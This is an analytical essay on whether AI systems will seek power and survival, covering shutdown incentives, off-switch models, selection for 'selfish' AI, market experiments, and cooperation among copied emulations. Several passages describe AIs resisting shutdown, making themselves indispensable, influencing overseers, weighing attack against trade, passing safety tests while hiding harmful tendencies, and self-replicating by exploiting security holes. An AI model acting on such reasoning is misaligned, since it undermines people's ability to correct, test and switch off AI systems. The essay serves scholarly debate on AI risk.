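In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow examined what instrumental rationality would lead an agent with random desires to do. He found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires, and give it more choices later, but he didn't find a bias towards survival. Clark (2026) quotes him in *The Veto Variable* as saying that "we should not give better than even odds" to such an agent promoting its own survival.

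Clark replies that the argument needs no assumption about random desires. If a goal requires an agent to keep running for a certain time, an earlier shutdown makes success less likely by definition. This is correct, but it applies only to agents with such a goal. Clark also concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size is not enough for a prediction.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the thesis. He measures an agent's power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. A destroyed agent has only one, the distribution that results if it does nothing. An agent that survives can also do nothing, and it usually has other options, so an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose survival. The idea resembles the bias towards later choices that Gallow accepts,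 so he and Tarsney may disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

In most real choices, though, each option opens some possibilities and closes others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can then predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. In position X, an agent can rule out one outcome, and the other three become equally likely. In position Y, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the others. If an agent gives a satisfactory outcome the value 1 and any other outcome 0, the best it can expect is:

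| | Position X | Position Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agent satisfied with every outcome except one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Agent satisfied with only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers X, since it mainly wants to avoid the one bad result. An agent that is hard to please prefers Y. Which position gives more useful power therefore depends on the kind of agent that will occupy it.

This problem mostly disappears when an agent can gain near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Those outcomes almost surely include whatever the agent wants most. An agent with nearly any goal would therefore do better to take the power, unless the attempt requires too great a sacrifice or risk, or the agent already expects to do very well without it. But Tarsney thinks the thesis may be of relatively little use in predicting what future AI systems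 will do if many others can hold them in check. His version is most useful for predicting the behaviour of an AI without serious rivals, as in Bostrom's strongest case.

### From "useful" to "will be pursued"

Bostrom argues that because power would be useful to agents, they will probably pursue it. Thorstad argues that this step needs its own defence. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent can have many goals, and what helps with one may do great damage to the others. Even an agent that seeks power may seek only a little, as most people do when they want a salary but not to rule the world. Warnings that AI will permanently disempower humanity depend on AIs seeking enormous power and accepting terrible consequences for everyone else.

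The usual defence is that developers will probably give AIs the wrong goals by accident. Thorstad agrees that this may happen to some extent, but he says that slightly wrong goals are not enough to cause a catastrophe. An AI that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would have a wrong goal but do no harm. A catastrophe requires an AI that gives far too little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or values something else so highly that it would accept human disempowerment to get it.

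Thorstad tests this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to run more trials. He asked GPT-4o whether it would do that, and it said no and gave sensible moral reasons. The answer shows that the model could identify what people would object to, but it is weak evidence of how a more capable system would act during a long task, since a system that intended to do harm could give the same answer. Some models have resisted shutdown in experiments, though clearer instructions often reduced or removed the resistance.

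Thorstad shows that the leading arguments are incomplete, but this doesn't show that AIs won't seek power. Tarsney points out that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power should worry us. But a 50% chance of power-seeking does not support the claim that artificial minds would *only* survive and expand.

### Reasons to accept being switched off

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad similarly distinguishes an AI having a use for staying on from it resisting a request to stop. His dog wants to eat something it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. An AI could likewise prefer to keep working, yet prefer to stop if asked. A shutdown request also gives the AI information, because people who urgently want it to stop probably have a reason.

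Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *The Off-Switch Game*, use a simple model to study when an AI would leave its off switch alone. Suppose it has a plan that it thinks has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person in charge and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Carrying out the plan at once is worth 2 on average, and shutting down is worth 0. If the AI instead waits for a person who will approve a good plan and stop a bad one, its expected value is

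$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$$

So an AI that wants what the person wants, but isn't sure what that is, does better by leaving the switch alone. With these numbers, this holds if the person judges correctly more than 60% of the time. An AI that was certain of its goal and trusted its own judgement over the person's would not have this reason to leave the switch alone.

Designers could also try to remove the wish for a longer life. Elliott Thornley proposes agents that have no preference between futures of different lengths. Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained simple agents of this kind in grid worlds, where they collected coins and could press a button to prolong the game. The agents learned to choose between a short game and a long one almost at random, and then to collect nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had. Thorstad objects that such an agent gives up whatever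 it could have gained from a longer game, which could be a great deal. The worlds were also tiny, so the method may not work for advanced systems, but the experiment shows that competence at a task doesn't always bring a preference for lasting longer.

### Trade and force

An AI could expand without taking anything by force. Omohundro lists trade first among the ways an AI could get resources that belong to others, followed by manipulation, theft, domination and murder. If the AI's goals give no weight to other people, its choice depends on what it expects to gain and lose by each method. Suppose trading with humans would bring it 40 units of resources over time, while an attack would bring 100 if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. If the attack has a 30% chance of success, it is worth 30 units on average, so the AI does better by trading. Attacking becomes the better choice if the chance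 of success is 90%, because the average rises to 90 units.

Trade therefore protects people fairly well from AIs that would probably lose a fight, but poorly from an AI close to absolute power. Bostrom gives a similar warning about an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. It might cooperate with people while that produced more digits, then destroy them as soon as it predicted that doing so would produce more.

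The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), ask how to make bargaining the better choice. They argue that humans and AIs with conflicting goals are by default in a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting means trying to disempower the other side. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue. An AI with secure property could expect a long series of profitable exchanges, which it would lose by attacking. This works only if the AI trusts humans not to take the rights away and humans still have something it wants to buy. Omohundro also wants laws and enforcement for AI, but he would combine them with cooperative goals, which would still have some effect on an AI that could break the law without being punished.

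Bargains also need promises that the other side can believe. If people are about to switch off a paperclip-making AI, it could promise to look after them, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once the danger had passed. Bostrom suggests that an agent in this position might make keeping its promises a final goal and let others verify the change. An AI could therefore have a good reason to change the goals that the argument expects it to protect. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the idea that an agent might also give itself a desire for costly revenge and show this to others as a deterrent.

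One agent can gain power without another losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each accept anyone's suggestion, so each has complete power over the toppings. Agents fight over power when they want different things and won't give way. Copies that share a final goal could be much like the friends, but humans and AIs with different goals would not be. Even then, as Thorstad reports, Gallow argues that disempowering humans might close off options for an AI, because it would have fewer agents to interact with.

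Clark describes how an AI could gain control without trade or violence. An AI that valued human welfare would have no reason to destroy humanity, but it might still want to prevent anyone from overruling it. It could make itself indispensable, or influence the few people with the authority to switch it off. Any harm to those few would count for very little if its goal added up the welfare of billions. The argument depends on the AI seeing no value in being corrected. If it expected its overseers to catch some of its mistakes, it would have a reason to leave them able to switch it off.

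## The argument that competition will select for selfish AI

An AI could become indispensable without planning to. Suppose a company runs two AI systems, one that it can easily switch off and one so entangled with daily operations that removing it would stop the business. When the company cuts its budget, it will probably remove the first, and later systems are more likely to resemble the one it kept. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, uses a similar example in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) to explain why AIs that resist removal would become more common. He concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish.

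Hendrycks argues that AI development meets the conditions for Darwinian selection. Companies and armies want AIs for different jobs, so the systems vary. Developers reuse old designs, data and code, so traits carry over. Some systems also gain more users and imitators than others. He compares this to the history of web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users as it failed on more and more websites, and Microsoft built its successor, Edge, on the technology behind Chrome, a rival browser.

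Hendrycks relies on the Price equation, which biologists use to track how the average of a trait changes. If every system passes on its trait unchanged, the equation reduces to

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w}$$

Here $z$ is how much of the trait a system has, and $w$ is the number of successors it leaves, counting itself if it survives. The bars mark averages. A trait spreads when systems with more of it leave more successors. This holds for browsers as well as animals, but we can't learn from the equation which traits are associated with leaving more successors in a particular population, so Hendrycks needs a separate argument for that.

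Hendrycks argues that competition rewards AIs with fewer scruples. One company might tell its AI never to break the law, while a rival tells its AI only to avoid getting caught, or to risk getting caught when the profits would cover the fine. The rival's AI can do everything the law-abiding one can and more, so it will usually earn more. Other companies then imitate the rival or lose business. Companies also save money by checking their AIs less, so people gradually hand over more decisions to them. Hendrycks thinks competition has already made AI somewhat less safe. Engineers could inspect the rules in Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. AlphaZero taught itself by playing millions of games, which made it stronger and more versatile but much harder to understand.

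### What "selfish" means here

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an AI's own information to spread, often at the expense of others. The AI need not intend this. He says an AI often behaves selfishly when it automates a task and leaves someone jobless. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with two colleagues, also counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to interpret, because people then lose some control.

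By this standard, a spreadsheet that replaced a bookkeeper was also selfish. Selection may well favour selfishness in this broad sense, but that doesn't mean it favours AIs that would attack people. Elsewhere in the paper, Hendrycks makes the much stronger claim that selfish AIs "will have no motivation to cooperate with humans".

Hendrycks's definition of selfishness also includes favouring one's relatives. An AI that let someone delete it so that a thousand of its copies could run would count as selfish, because its information would spread. An AI that is selfish in this sense could cooperate perfectly with its copies. His argument therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that AIs will expand than to the claim that each one will try to preserve itself.

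### Why kinship and reciprocity might leave humans out

Hendrycks accepts that selection often produces cooperation. An animal may help a partner that will return the favour, and a person may help in public to earn a good reputation. Both behaviours benefit the helper only while the other side has something to offer. He says people rarely cooperate with ravens because we don't have that kind of relationship with them. AIs far more capable than humans might trade favours among themselves and leave us out. But even a much cleverer AI would need the chips and electricity that people control, so we would still have something to offer.

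He expects kinship to work against us as well. We are more closely related to cows than to AIs, and we wouldn't want AIs to treat us as we treat cows. (He states Hamilton's rule the wrong way round, but the correct version supports his point about humans.) AIs have more in common with one another than with us, so he expects them to favour one another.

Hamilton's rule gives us a reason to expect loyalty among copies of the same model, but not among AIs in general. Relatedness depends on who the competitors are, and an AI's competitors will often be other AIs. Two copies of the same model are closely related by this measure, but models from two rival companies may not be, even though both are software.

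Groups whose members cooperate can also beat groups whose members cheat. Hendrycks thinks this won't help humans either, because groups made up only of AIs would outcompete mixed groups once humans contributed nothing. Like Hinton, he uses chimpanzees to show that loyalty within a group can go with cruelty to outsiders. But those outsiders are also chimpanzees, so groups of AIs might fight each other as fiercely as they fought us.

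Hendrycks also does not want to rely on AIs becoming more moral as they become more intelligent. This would protect us only if there are moral truths that reason can discover, those truths are good for humans, and AIs act on them. An AI might decide, for example, that it ought to maximise the total pleasure in the world. It could then conclude that humans use too much space and energy and that AIs should replace them.

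Hendrycks considers incentives, an artificial conscience and institutions more promising. People who cooperate can band together against someone who exploits them, and he suggests that coalitions of AIs, along with human regulators, could restrain dangerous AIs. He thinks each safeguard has weaknesses, so he wants to use several at once.

### Lions and dogs

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich agree that AI development meets the minimal conditions for selection. But they don't think we can infer from this whether AIs will be selfish.

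Hendrycks uses lions as an example of how selection can spread violent behavior without anyone choosing it. Male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered, which makes the mother ready to mate again sooner. The killers then father more cubs of their own, so the habit spreads. Hendrycks cites an estimate that such killings account for a quarter of cub deaths.

Boudry and Friederich compare AI to dogs instead. Dogs vary in aggression, and puppies inherit some of it. When a dog attacks people, its owner usually puts it down or at least doesn't breed from it. The Price equation applies to both lions and dogs, but violent lions tend to leave more offspring, while violent dogs tend to leave fewer because people decide which dogs breed. They argue that Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include dog breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection.

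They use an idea from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" with several dimensions. A textbook case of evolution has accurate but imperfect inheritance, and individuals succeed because of their own features rather than luck. Other cases are Darwinian only to some degree. Successful empires grow at the expense of others, for example, but they have no clear offspring. Most computer viruses multiply without mutating. Three dimensions are enough to compare lions, dogs and AI:

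| | Lions | Dogs | Commercial AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where new variations come from | Mutation and sex | Mutation and sex | Mostly deliberate changes, some of them large |
| Where traits come from | Two parents | Two parents | Earlier models and ideas borrowed from rivals |
| What decides who leaves successors | Survival and mating | Breeders' choices | Choices by developers, customers and regulators |

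When companies borrow from each other's AI systems, the lines of descent mix, which weakens selection but doesn't make the surviving systems less selfish. Whether they turn out selfish depends mainly on who or what determines which systems leave successors.

Boudry and Friederich use "domestication" to mean only that humans control reproduction, so a domesticated AI could still be dangerous. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army might breed AIs to kill. In a plain-language version of *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry adds that domestic cattle still struggle when people try to slaughter them, because thousands of years of breeding have not removed the instinct to survive. AI has no wild ancestors, so that instinct should be easier to remove, though language models may still have picked up a fear of death from human writing.

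### What a formal model would have to settle

Soon after Hendrycks's paper appeared, the economist Tyler Cowen asked for a formal model in a Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*. He wrote that evolutionary biology and economics are full of such models, so he couldn't see why Hendrycks had drawn such extreme conclusions without one. He also objected to Hendrycks's anecdotes about bad incentives. In one, a dog in Paris pushed children into the Seine because people gave it a steak for each rescue. In another, people in colonial Delhi bred cobras to collect a bounty on them, though Cowen thinks this probably never happened.

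Cowen wanted the model to account for people copying and recommending the AIs that please them. Few of us want a ruthless assistant, so AIs should evolve to please us, at least for a while. He also wanted it to include contracts. Economists have shown that if a worker doesn't mind risk, an employer can charge the worker a fixed fee and let them keep the rest of what the work earns. The worker then has every reason to do it well. This could work for an AI that wants what people pay it, but it is less useful against a catastrophe, because no contract can make an AI pay for more damage than it can afford.

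A small calculation shows why such a model would need numbers. Let $b$ be the number of new copies that users order each year for every system in use, and $d$ the share of systems that operators remove. Each system then leaves, on average,

$$w = 1 + b - d$$

Suppose that each year users order 0.5 new copies of a popular system for every existing copy, and operators remove 40% of the old ones because they are easy to replace. A less popular system gets 0.2 new copies per existing copy, but operators remove only 5% of the old ones because it is so entangled with other software. The popular system has a $w$ of 1.10 and the entangled one 1.15. If they start in equal numbers, the entangled system's share grows from 50% to about 51% after a year and 71% after twenty. But if users notice the problem and order only 0.1 new copies of the entangled system per existing copy, its $w$ falls to 1.05 and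 the popular system's share grows instead.

Cowen's point about pleasing people concerns $b$, since users and developers copy a system because they like what it does. The entangled system succeeds through $d$, since it lasts even if nobody wants it anymore. Both kinds of selection can act on the same systems at once, and neither Cowen nor Hendrycks estimates which would be stronger.

### When the breeders compete

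Hendrycks mainly worries that companies will have to develop ruthless AIs because their rivals do. Boudry and Friederich answer that airlines compete fiercely too, yet flying has become much safer. Passengers want safe flights, regulators set standards, and an airline that neglects safety can go bankrupt. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures that contributed to the company's collapse. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards.

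But an airline's customers are themselves at risk if a plane is unsafe, whereas people who buy an AI may gain from harm that it does to someone else, as when a trading firm's AI manipulates a market. Boudry argues, probably correctly, that even hostile states want weapons that obey them. This kind of selection would produce AIs that cooperate with their owners rather than with people in general.

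Boudry restated the domestication argument in May 2026, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* and a Quillette version, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. He was responding to *Evolvable AI*, a paper by two biologists and an AI researcher (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry). They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They object that users, hobbyists and competitors can all copy and modify AI models whose weights are public, which looks more like ecology than breeding. Boudry replies that thousands of people also bred dogs and crops. Their tastes differed, so dogs evolved in many directions, and he thinks AIs are similarly unlikely to converge on one selfish type.

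This is a good reply where buyers' tastes differ, but nearly every buyer prefers a cheaper AI. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested what selection for cheapness could do. They ran markets of 20 agents for 25 rounds and gave every agent the same arithmetic problem in each round. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one, whose prompt they adapted from a successful agent's.

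Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. An agent that wrote 309 tokens per problem, the average at the start, lost 209 units each round and went bankrupt in the fifth.

| Average over ten runs | First round | Last round |
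|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, market that fined errors | 37% | 94% |
| Correct answers, market that charged for tokens | 37% | 10% |
| Tokens per answer, market that fined errors | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens per answer, market that charged for tokens | 309 | 160 |

The model calculates better when it writes out its working, but doing so uses more tokens. Charging for tokens therefore selected for prompts that discouraged working, such as "You are a silent calculator". No agent knew the rules of its market, got any feedback or remembered earlier rounds, so none could have planned this.

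The results support both sides. The market that fined errors produced accurate agents, much as Boudry and Cowen would expect. The market that charged for tokens produced almost useless ones, although nobody had selected for wrong answers. A breeder who selects for one trait can also get another. Real customers would eventually notice that 90% of their sums were wrong, so the danger is greater where nobody checks the work. Pilgrim and colleagues used one model and one kind of task, and their agents never interacted, so we can't tell whether selection would make agents less cooperative. But the experiment does show that selection can act among instances with identical weights, as long as their instructions differ.

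### Selecting for the appearance of tameness

Breeders can select only for what they can observe. Hendrycks points out that a product can spread because it is useful or merely appears useful. Developers reward AIs for answers that people judge to be right, so an AI that knows more than its judges may earn more reward by telling them what they expect to hear.

Boudry and Friederich consider an AI that works out how humans are selecting it and hides its selfish aims. They argue that such an AI would already be selfish, so selection wouldn't explain how it became that way. A Darwinian explanation would need selfishness to build up over many generations without the developers noticing and selecting against it.

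But selection can favour systems that only appear tame, even if none of them is scheming. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 systems have a harmful tendency, and a safety test catches 80 of them. The developers discard those 80, so the harmful share falls from 10% to about 2% (20 out of 920), but the remaining 20 all pass the test. If their successors inherit whatever hid the tendency, running the same test again won't remove them, and their share will grow if the tendency also makes money.

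Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, likewise argue that people will have to judge complex AIs by their behaviour, which makes it hard to test for rare catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that dog breeders had the same problem for thousands of years, since they knew nothing about genetics. That is true, but a dog that attacks once in ten years does far less damage than a catastrophic AI failure could.

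Boudry also argues that language models only appear to deceive. Biological deception evolved because it helped the deceiver's genes to spread, whereas a deployed model's future doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. This seems right for most conversations with a chatbot. But companies use tests to help decide which models to release and build on, so a model that misleads its testers can leave more successors. Boudry says that companies retrain models when they see deception, but this doesn't address deception they miss.

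Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also doubt the comparison with animals because breeders selected cows and corn for traits that had little effect on whether humans could control them. Developers select AIs for intelligence, which has allowed humans to control everything else. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any human without becoming harder to control. But a chess program evaluates only moves on the board, so it never needed to understand the people running it. An AI that runs a business has to understand people to do its job.

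### When AIs do the breeding

Hendrycks expects humans to lose influence over each new generation once AIs develop their own successors. Boudry and Friederich reply that this would not be blind selection either, because advanced AIs would have the foresight to plan their own development and little reason to leave it to slow trial and error.

That may be so, but the comparison with dogs was reassuring because the breeders were human. If AIs choose their successors, the result depends on what those AIs want. An AI that preferred successors like itself would be selfish in Hendrycks's sense, and it could spread that trait much faster than blind selection could.

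AI systems already do some of a breeder's work. Boudry describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a language model rewrites a coding agent and the system tests whether the new version is better. The agents improve at the same coding skills used to make further versions. He points out that humans still chose the tests, so they control what the system selects for.

Control over the tests may not be enough if an AI writes all the candidates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote every new prompt in the market experiment, and Claude Opus 5 helped write its code. In populations with no market, where the researchers removed agents at random, accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. The rise was not statistically significant over ten runs and may have been chance, but the researchers could not rule out that the model tended to write prompts that encouraged more working. Such a bias could change a population even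 without selection, and a human making the final choice would see only the candidates the AI had produced.

It is also hard to say where breeding ends and an ecosystem begins. A company might let its agents rewrite, test and deploy one another overnight, and have a person read a summary in the morning. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

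Boudry thinks some AIs will probably start to reproduce without supervision eventually, by accident or malice. Müller and colleagues consider the danger more urgent, because language models have already copied themselves in experiments by exploiting security holes. They also warn that imperfect attempts to wipe out such systems would leave behind the ones best at evading control, as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria.

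Both sides want to restrict self-replicating AI. If some escape anyway, Boudry expects a long arms race like the one against computer viruses, with domesticated AIs hunting the feral ones. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. But a parasite that killed all its hosts would usually die too, whereas feral AIs would depend on people only while people run the power stations and make the chips. The comparison therefore becomes less reassuring as AIs take over that work.

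## Copies that work for one another in the scenarios of Hanson and Shulman

AIs that took over the power stations and chip factories would depend less on people and more on one another, and an AI's easiest partners to find would be its own copies. Robin Hanson, an economist, and Carl Shulman, who later wrote about digital minds with Bostrom, have given two of the most detailed accounts of how copies might treat each other. Both imagine that engineers can scan a person's brain and run a working model of it as software. Such an emulation, which Hanson calls an "em", would have the person's memories, habits, empathy and fear of death. We therefore can't learn from these scenarios what a mind without empathy would do, but we can see what copying might change in a mind otherwise like ours.

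### Hanson's clans

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumes that ems arrive while other kinds of AI are still less than halfway to human ability, so employers want many of them. An employer could train one em for a job and then copy it a million times. Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage would fall to the cost of running the em's hardware, plus a share of its training costs and whatever it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. Suppose the hardware costs $10 a day and an em earns $50. Making more copies is profitable until so many ems offer the same work that each earns little more than $10, so ems would multiply even if they had no desire to.

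Competition also reduces the number of different people. Few employers will pay for the second-best accountant if they can have another copy of the best one. Hanson told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that most ems would be copies of the best few hundred humans. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* reports that he imagines competing groups of billions or even trillions of copies. He calls all the copies of one person a clan. Because its members know each other very well, he expects them to trust their clan more than we trust our families or an identical twin. A clan would therefore borrow money, accept legal liability and negotiate wages as a unit.

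Most ems in the book are "spurs", copies that start work in the morning and retire or end by the evening. Using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three. Hanson thinks ems would see the end of a spur as something like choosing not to remember part of the day, rather than as a death.

This trust does not extend far beyond the clan. Large clans discriminate against smaller ones, and Hanson expects nepotism to be a worse problem than in human families, so ems would need strong rules against it. Ordinary humans could no longer earn wages and would have to live on what they owned. Hanson compares them to today's retirees, whom we rarely kill or rob. Ems also eventually retire in his scenario, so they would have a selfish reason to protect the savings of those who no longer work.

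### Shulman's superorganisms

Copies cooperate even more closely in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). Shulman defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. He expects superorganisms to outcompete emulations that care about their own survival, mostly because a superorganism can freely delete its members.

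Human workers get tired, bored and distracted. A superorganism could save an emulation's state when it was working at its best, run a fresh copy for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The group could also try different teaching methods on thousands of copies, keep the one that learned most, and delete the rest to free up hardware. An emulation that cared about its own survival would try to escape either arrangement.

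Even a small advantage could decide the competition when wages barely cover costs. Suppose ordinary emulations earn 10 a day and pay 10 to rent hardware, while members of a superorganism produce 12 on the same machines. As the superorganism expands, it can bid the rent up to 11 and still profit, but the others can no longer afford to run. A country could ban the practice, but Shulman warns that it might then fall behind a country that allowed it.

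Shulman gives several reasons why a human-like mind might accept deletion. Some people think psychological continuity matters more than the survival of a particular body. In a survey he cites, over a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds a functionally identical copy elsewhere. Slightly fewer leaned towards the view that the person dies. Someone who believes the person survives might regard being replaced by last night's backup as no worse than forgetting an evening of drinking. Others might fear deletion but accept it for a cause, as a soldier accepts the risk of death. Those choosing whom to copy could look for these attitudes as well as for skill.

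A superorganism whose members cooperate perfectly could be very dangerous to everyone else. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other in a surprise attack, though retaliation would kill 90% of the attackers. For people who care about their own survival, attacking means a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could replace its lost members once it had built new hardware, so it might consider the attack worthwhile. Hanson is less worried because he expects ems to fear the destruction of war even if they do not fear death.

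Copying might also help rivals trust each other. Shulman suggests that two superorganisms could set up inspection teams with members from both sides. If both sides regularly reset the inspectors to a saved state, the teams could report treaty violations without carrying military secrets home. Human inspectors could not offer this assurance, because they remember what they have seen.

### Shared values or contracts

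In a blog post replying to Shulman, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson argues that ems could get most of these gains through property rights, contracts and trade. Before an em is copied, it could agree that the new copy will start with certain resources and end when the copy can no longer pay for hardware. Ems would need property rights anyway to stop other clans from robbing or enslaving them, and extending those rights to dealings within a clan would cost little.

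Hanson also doubts that shared values alone would produce good coordination. Two copies that both want to protect a forest might still guard the same gate and leave the other side unprotected. In nature and in human organisations, loyalty tends to be strong in small groups and much weaker in large ones. He accepts that copies of one highly trained worker would find it somewhat easier to coordinate, but sees no reason to expect this to unite a whole civilisation.

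Hanson is probably right that contracts could secure much of the cooperation between copies, but a contract that requires a party to die is the hardest to enforce. A spur that no longer wants to die in the evening gains nothing by keeping its promise, and nobody can fine it afterwards. Someone would have to switch it off by force. Shulman's members need less policing, so the choice between the two schemes depends partly on whether enforcing such contracts takes more resources than keeping copies loyal.

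### Hamilton's rule for exact copies

Shulman compares superorganisms to multicellular bodies and insect colonies, in which individuals also give up their own reproduction. Hamilton's rule helps explain why selection could favour this among copies. Suppose an act leaves the helper with 1 fewer expected successor and the recipient with 1.5 more. Selection opposes the act between full siblings, because relatedness times benefit ($rb$) is only 0.75, less than the helper's loss of 1. It favours the act between exact copies competing with unrelated minds, because $rb$ is then 1.5.

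The calculation changes when the competitors are copies too. Krupp and Maciejewski (2022), in *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice*, write relatedness as

$$r = \frac{Q-\hat Q}{1-\hat Q}$$

Here $Q$ is the probability that the helper and the recipient carry the same version of a trait, and $\hat Q$ is that probability for the helper and a typical competitor. For exact copies $Q$ is 1, so $r$ is also 1 as long as some competitors differ. But if the population can't grow, every gain comes at someone's expense. In the example, the helper loses 1 successor and the recipient gains 1.5, so competitors must lose 0.5. If those competitors are also copies, their losses cancel part of the gain. For exact copies, the overall benefit to the trait is

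$$(b-c)(1-\hat Q)$$

This is 0.5 if none of the competitors are copies and 0.1 if 80% are. If all are copies, it is zero and $r$ is undefined, because there is no other version of the trait for selection to work against.

Whether a copy's sacrifice helps its clan also depends on who loses out. If a copy gives up its place so that another can win a job from a rival clan, their clan grows, but if the other copy takes the job from a third member, the clan gains nothing and may lose the first copy's place to a stranger. Biologists have found similar cases in nature. West, Pen and Griffin (2002), in *Cooperation and Competition between Relatives*, describe male fig wasps, whose competition for mates is so severe that it cancels any selection for helping relatives. In an influential 1992 model, local competition exactly offset the benefit of helping nearby relatives, but Whitlock and Van Dyken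 (2011), in *Altruism in viscous populations revisited*, found that the two do not exactly cancel.

Pizzari and Foster (2008), in *Sperm Sociality*, explain why honeybee queens from the same colony fight to the death even though they are usually half-sisters. Only one of them can head the colony, and each carries genes that the other lacks. When two exact copies compete for one machine, the same traits survive whichever one wins, so selection does not favor fighting between them.

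But Pizzari and Foster also say that biologists should measure relatedness at the genes behind a behaviour. Suppose one em learns to cheat its clan and every later copy of it starts with that habit. Those copies may share nearly all their memories with their loyal relatives, but they are not related to them in the respect that matters for cheating. Hamilton's rule has held up even in experiments with evolving robots, but it would support loyalty among ems only as long as the loyalty itself was copied faithfully.

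### Cooperation because the other will choose alike

Selection takes many generations, but two copies could have a reason to cooperate the first time they meet. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in a June 1983 column, *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery*, that ideally rational thinkers in identical positions will reach the same conclusion and should take this into account. Fourny (2017) writes that such "superrational" players "only reason on the diagonal" of the payoff table, where both players make the same choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, the diagonal contains mutual cooperation, worth 3 points each, and mutual defection, worth 1 point each, so a superrational player who cares only about its own points should cooperate.

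The copies needn't be perfectly alike for this to work. Suppose a copy thinks there is a probability $p$ that the other will make the same choice, whichever choice that is. With the usual payoffs, cooperating is worth $3p$ on average and defecting is worth $p+5(1-p)$. Cooperation is better when

$$p > \frac{5}{7}$$

or about 71%. Two ems copied an hour ago might easily be that similar. After ten years in different jobs, they might not be.

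Hofstadter also tried a version of the game on twenty people he knew. Each made one choice that counted against all nineteen others, with the usual points paid in dollars. If everyone had cooperated, each would have received $57. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each. The science writer Martin Gardner defected with regret. The players were clever and had similar information, but they had no strong reason to think the others would reason as they did.

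A causal decision theorist, who judges an act only by what it brings about, would reject the argument even for exact copies, because one copy's choice can't cause the other to do anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that defecting earns more points whether the other cooperates or defects. Defenders of mirrored choice reply that copies who accept this reasoning get 1 point each, while copies who reject it get 3. The causal theorist can grant this and still say that each cooperating copy would have earned 5 by defecting.

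Philosophers still disagree about which side is right, but what copies will do depends mainly on which argument they find convincing. Even exact copies will both defect if they accept the causal argument. But a causal reasoner still has a reason to prepare for such games before it is copied. Shulman considers an emulation, A, that cares equally about its two future copies, B and C, but expects them not to care about each other. A would want to change this, because its own preferences are better satisfied if B and C look after one another.

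### When copies come into conflict

Mirrored choice works only when the copies face the same decision. Suppose an em agrees in the morning to make a spur that will do an hour of dull work and then end. After the copying, both remember agreeing, but only the original will live through the evening. If each has the goal "that I survive", the spur wants to cancel the arrangement and the original wants to keep it. The spur can't assume that the original will choose as the spur does, because the original isn't facing deletion.

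Even copies in identical positions can have a problem if only one machine is left, because copies that always choose alike would both claim it or both give it up. They could agree to toss a coin for it, which gives each an even chance. This is better for both than a fight that might destroy the machine, but the loser still has to accept the result.

Diverging memories cause conflict more slowly. A copy that manages a factory for years may come to care more about the workers there than about its clan. Hanson expects ems to identify strongly with their jobs and teams once they can take their clan for granted. In his scenario, clans avoid situations where members would argue or compete, and he thinks copies may bond better if they rarely meet.

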